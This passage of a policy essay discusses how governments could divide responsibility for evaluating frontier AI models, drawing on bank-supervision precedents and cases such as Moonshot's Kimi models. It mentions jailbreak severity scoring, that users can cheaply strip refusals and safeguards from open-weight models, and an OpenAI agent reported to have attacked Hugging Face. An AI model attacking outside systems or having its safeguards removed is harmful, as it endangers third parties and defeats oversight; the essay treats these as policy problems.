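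Governments would also need to agree on which problems justify a warning. The supplement suggested that home supervisors tell hosts how serious a problem must be before they want to hear about it. Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It is based on how far a jailbreak goes beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. Evaluation bodies could promise to warn each other within a day about anything above an agreed score. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first measure. Developers have a reason to score their own faults leniently, so an evaluation body should check the score.

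### What host countries can offer or withhold

Britain's best offer is the testing skill of AISI, which has found faults that American developers then fixed. Washington loses that help when it keeps a model from the institute. The prospect of losing it did not prevent the cut-off in June or the request in September. It may have contributed to the reversal in October, but the administration has not explained why it changed course. Most host countries have no comparable institute.

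A host country can threaten to buy from another supplier later, but it cannot usefully threaten to keep out a model that the home country is already withholding. The Trump administration wants other countries to adopt American AI, and Brookings argues that the June order undermined the administration's export programme by giving those countries new reasons to distrust American suppliers. Some countries already prefer Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can switch off from abroad once a user has downloaded them. These models make the threat to switch suppliers believable for ordinary office work, but less so for the most advanced cyber defence, where a host may have no good alternative.

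A country with plenty of electricity could make prompt notice of restrictions a condition of letting an American developer build data centres there. Norway and the United Arab Emirates, which have American-backed projects, may be able to do this. Europe as a whole has less to bargain with because it lacks large data centres and power generation, as The Decoder notes. Hosting the data centres would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because Anthropic had to obey the American order wherever it served the model.

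Host countries could require any developer that sells in their market to tell the local evaluation body as soon as its home government restricts a model, unless the home country's law forbids disclosure. Anthropic announced the June order within hours, so American law evidently allowed disclosure in that case. Such a rule would cost little and would not depend on the home government to notify host countries. It would fail if the home government ordered the company to keep quiet, and the host would learn only what the company knew.

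European experts disagree about how much to rely on bargaining. The Decoder reports that some want massive joint investment in European AI, while others think Europe cannot compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. The funding gap supports the second view for now. The British government's fund for home-grown developers is £500 million, less than a thousandth of investors' valuation of Anthropic in June. A country could spend many times that and still depend on American models for years.

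An access agreement would be most useful if it covered emergencies as well as routine tests. Britain and the EU could offer to share the faults they find, and ask in return for notice of restrictions and continued access for their evaluation bodies while a restriction lasts. In June, even British government testers counted as foreign nationals. Exempting a few named evaluators would have let British staff examine Amazon's jailbreak alongside the Americans. This would have added little risk, because they had already been testing the same safeguards before the launch.

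## Models that no country is responsible for evaluating

An access agreement between governments assumes that the home country controls the model and that a host country can still refuse it, but a developer may publish the model's weights, use the model only inside the company, or have its managers in one country and its chips in another. Models also change after testing, and many countries have no evaluation body.

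### Open-weight models

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. For those twelve days, Moonshot ran the model on computers it controlled and could have withdrawn it. Now anyone can download and run it, and neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can get the copies back. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives the model a score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. So at least in coding, a model that no country can keep out is close to the frontier.

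Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data because it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33%. Removing the material was responsible, but Moonshot seems to have decided by itself that 81% was low enough.

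China could gain a say in such decisions. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software weaknesses. It is unclear whether these rules would cover a general-purpose model with published weights. If they did, China could stop a dangerous model before its weights are published, after which no government can stop it.

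The US centre, CAISI, has tested several Chinese models, usually around their release or soon after. It evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month the model came out. In April 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). In its report on GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, CAISI pointed out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. An evaluator should therefore assume that attackers will have such a model without any safeguards, however well the safeguards held up in tests.

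A government can still test an open-weight model before its weights are published if the developer first offers it as an online service. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American evaluators, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. If the tests had shown K3 to be much more dangerous, the two governments would have had four days to persuade Moonshot to wait. The evaluators ran only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted. They may have been reluctant to send secret tasks to a developer's servers.

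Publication does solve one problem for host countries, because their testers no longer need anyone's permission and no home government can cut off their access as Washington did in June. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests that the private evaluator Irregular ran on its own copy of K3. Just storing K3's 2.8 trillion parameters at one byte each would take the memory of about 35 Nvidia H100 chips, which a small country could rent. But its testers would get full access at the same time as everyone else.

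The nearest precedent in banking is the shell bank, which has a licence from a country where nobody manages it. A host country cannot close a shell bank's local office because it has none. In 2001 the United States banned American banks from holding accounts for foreign shell banks, which cut them off from the dollar system. A host country could similarly forbid its hospitals, power companies and cloud providers to run an open-weight model until a trusted evaluator had tested it. That would protect the hospitals from a faulty model, but criminals would ignore the ban.

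Such bans would need credible tests, but the United States competes with the companies it is testing. When the US centre published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, the Commerce Secretary said it showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", according to CAISI. The measurements may be sound, but a third country would probably trust the joint British and American test of K3 more.

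### Models used only inside the company

A developer can use a new model on its own code and research before any customer gets it, and may never sell it. Internal deployment doesn't put the model on any host's market, but it can still harm outsiders. For example, The Decoder reports that Hugging Face needed real effort and the help of open-weight models to fend off the OpenAI agent that attacked it in July. Theft would be worse, because a thief who copied the weights would have a powerful model that no host had examined, without the filters that a developer normally puts around it.

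EU law is unclear on internal deployment. A recital of the EU AI Act excludes a developer's own model from the duties for models if the developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) cites legal research that finds only narrow exceptions for internally deployed AI systems, but adds that nobody has worked out how to apply the duties in practice. The Commission could argue that a model that writes much of a company's code is essential to its products, but no court has tested that argument.

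American federal rules on internal use are voluntary. The June executive order lets a developer submit an unfinished model for assessment, but does not limit the developer's own use of it in the meantime.

California's frontier AI law, S.B. 53, requires large frontier developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and to send summaries to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months. But the summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, so a foreign government has no ordinary way to see them. CSIS notes that the law also leaves outside audits optional and requires developers only to disclose whether they had one.

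Bank supervisors solved a similar problem with consolidated supervision, in which the home country oversees a banking group's operations worldwide. A host country can demand this before it lets a bank in. It could likewise refuse to let an AI developer sell its public models there unless the developer's home country tests the internal ones. The EU's market might be large enough to make that demand effective, but Kenya's would not be.

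For this to be useful, the home country would have to test a model before the developer's staff start using it widely, which may be long before release. It would also have to know that the model exists. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission when a training run crosses the computing threshold, and this would be a good rule for home countries to copy.

### Deciding which country is home

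One developer's models can have connections to several countries, as Moonshot's case shows. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably for training (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). In November Bloomberg reported on documents showing a deal to rent 32 Nvidia servers in China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). The company was also reportedly looking for chips in Europe that it could use remotely (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Outsiders therefore don't know for certain where Moonshot trained its models.

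When the United States restricts chips, it now considers where the company using them is headquartered. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. Suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide significant computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips, which is low for frontier training. The same week, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

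The rule's test suits a restriction, because the US government wants to cover any company with a Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent, but it is less suitable for deciding who evaluates a model. A laboratory in London with a parent in Shanghai would have two home countries, and each might wait for the other to evaluate its models. Something similar happened with the bank BCCI, and the EU responded by requiring banks to have their head offices in the country where they are registered.

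AI developers could keep their present structures if governments agreed on a test such as this:

1. The home country is where the people who can stop the model's training, change it or cancel its release normally work.
2. If they work in several countries, it is the country from which the ultimate parent company is managed.
3. The developer notifies that country before a large training run. If the country does not object within a fixed time, it accepts responsibility.
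4. Countries that hold the chips or the weights must guard them, identify the customer and help the home country's inspectors.

By this test, China is the home country of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro wherever Moonshot trained them, assuming that the company's managers in Beijing make these decisions. A test based on the data centre's location would give a strange result: if Kratsios is right, Thailand might have been responsible for evaluating K3, perhaps without knowing that anyone was training it there. Moonshot could also have changed the model's home country by renting chips in another country.

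Google DeepMind is a harder case because it has senior managers in London and a parent company in California. If the managers and the parent company can each stop a release, the second step makes the United States the home country, which matches how the US government treats the company. Britain could still help with the evaluation, since its courts have jurisdiction over many of the staff and records. For a developer organised like BCCI, the first step would have made Britain the home country.

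The test has two weaknesses. First, a developer could move its senior managers to a country with a lenient evaluator, so hosts would still need the right to reject a poor home authority. Second, naming a home country doesn't oblige that country to evaluate the model. China's existing rules don't require a test of hacking ability, so other countries would know whom to ask about K3.1 Pro but might get no answer.

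### Changes after release

An evaluation can be out of date within months even if the developer does not build a new model from scratch. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with a lot of further training. British and American testers reported in July that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. By Moonshot's figures, the hacking score then rose from 33% for K3 to 81% for K3.1 Pro in about three months. A host that had accepted K3 because of the July report would have learned little from it about K3.1 Pro.

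Ansari describes how a model can become more capable without further training, when it gets more computing power to work on each answer or when someone connects it to tools and a lasting memory. In one example, an ability that would normally take 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, if the model could make many attempts at each problem. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show how a model could fall below the threshold and still have the ability that worried regulators.

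Bank supervisors also approve firms that later change. Under the 1992 standards, home and host supervisors should reconsider how they divide their duties when a bank's structure changes, and they get regular reports from the bank in the meantime. This approach would work for models if the countries agreed on what counts as a significant change. For example, the developer could run a short, fixed set of tests on every update and send the results to the home evaluation body. A full evaluation would follow if the model's score on a dangerous ability rose by ten percentage points, or if the model gained a new power such as moving money. K3.1 Pro would easily have met the first condition.

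The bank remedy fails when a user makes the change. Someone who downloads K3.1 Pro can retrain it or connect it to new tools without telling Moonshot. One solution is to treat whoever modifies a model as its new developer, with a new home country. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines do this if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. But removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the threshold misses one of the most dangerous changes. Ansari finds that retraining can remove a model's built-in protections, while controls run by an outside platform can survive. Cloud companies could therefore enforce some rules on modified models, though not on copies that people run on their own machines.

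### Countries without an evaluation body

Some countries may soon have strict rules for AI developers but nobody able to check the developers' safety tests. Schwab and colleagues report that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers among the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Across the sample, about four in five of the organisations responsible for governing AI had mandates that predate general-purpose models. A data protection office, for example, could receive a developer's 200-page safety report and have no one who could judge whether the tests of the model's hacking ability were sound.

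The 1983 Concordat called for the home authority to step in where a host could not supervise a bank. For AI, this would mean asking the United States to test in Kiswahili or to check a model against Kenyan fraud methods. The United States might agree to a few such requests, but it has little reason to do much of this work for a small market.

Small countries can also share a supervisor. The Eastern Caribbean Central Bank supervises banks for eight small economies, none of which could easily support a full team of specialists. A regional evaluation body in East Africa or the Caribbean could judge foreign test results, run tests in local languages and rent computers to examine open-weight models. It would still need a developer's consent to test a closed model before release, but it could offer the developer one evaluation instead of several. Finding testers would probably still be the main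 difficulty.

### Risks that the home country leaves out

A home country may test a model well and still ignore some of the harm it can do. CSIS compared American state laws and bills on frontier AI with the EU's rules. The state measures cover weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human control, and most also cover loss of control. They count a risk as catastrophic only above a high threshold, such as more than 50 or 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The EU's list of risks also includes large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights.

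People used xAI's chatbot Grok to make fake nude images, a harm that would not meet the American thresholds. If a model helped criminals steal $50 million from Kenyan savers, the theft would not meet them either, though it could ruin thousands of people.

Bank supervisors also left out a risk when they wrote the Concordat in 1975. It did not address the delay between the two halves of a currency trade, which had made Herstatt's closure so damaging abroad. A settlement system designed to fix that one problem opened 28 years after Herstatt failed.

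Governments could act faster on AI if they listed each year the serious risks that the home country does not test for and assigned each one to a named evaluation body. Britain might test for loss of control, the EU for large-scale manipulation, and a regional body for fraud in African languages. Each would share its results with the others. This would cost much less than having every country test for every risk, but the developer or the home country would have to give those bodies access to the model.

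### Which gaps a better rule could close

Governments could close some of these gaps by agreeing on how to divide responsibility for evaluation. The other gaps exist because people can copy and modify a model in ways that have no equivalent for a bank.

| Gap | Cause | Best available remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear home country | Allocation | Choose the country where the developer's decision-makers work | The home country may not test |
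| Internal deployment | Mostly allocation | Make the home country responsible for every model the developer holds | Undeclared models and stolen weights |
| No local evaluation body | Mostly allocation | Share a regional body | Too few testers; access to closed models |
| Risks the home country leaves out | Allocation | Give each risk to a named evaluation body | That body needs access |
| Updates by the developer | Allocation | Run a short test on every update and a full one after a large change | Abilities that the short test misses |
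| Published weights | Difference from banks | Test before publication; restrict use by hospitals and cloud companies | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Changes by users | Difference from banks | Treat large modifiers as developers; use controls on cloud platforms | Private copies and cheap removal of refusals |
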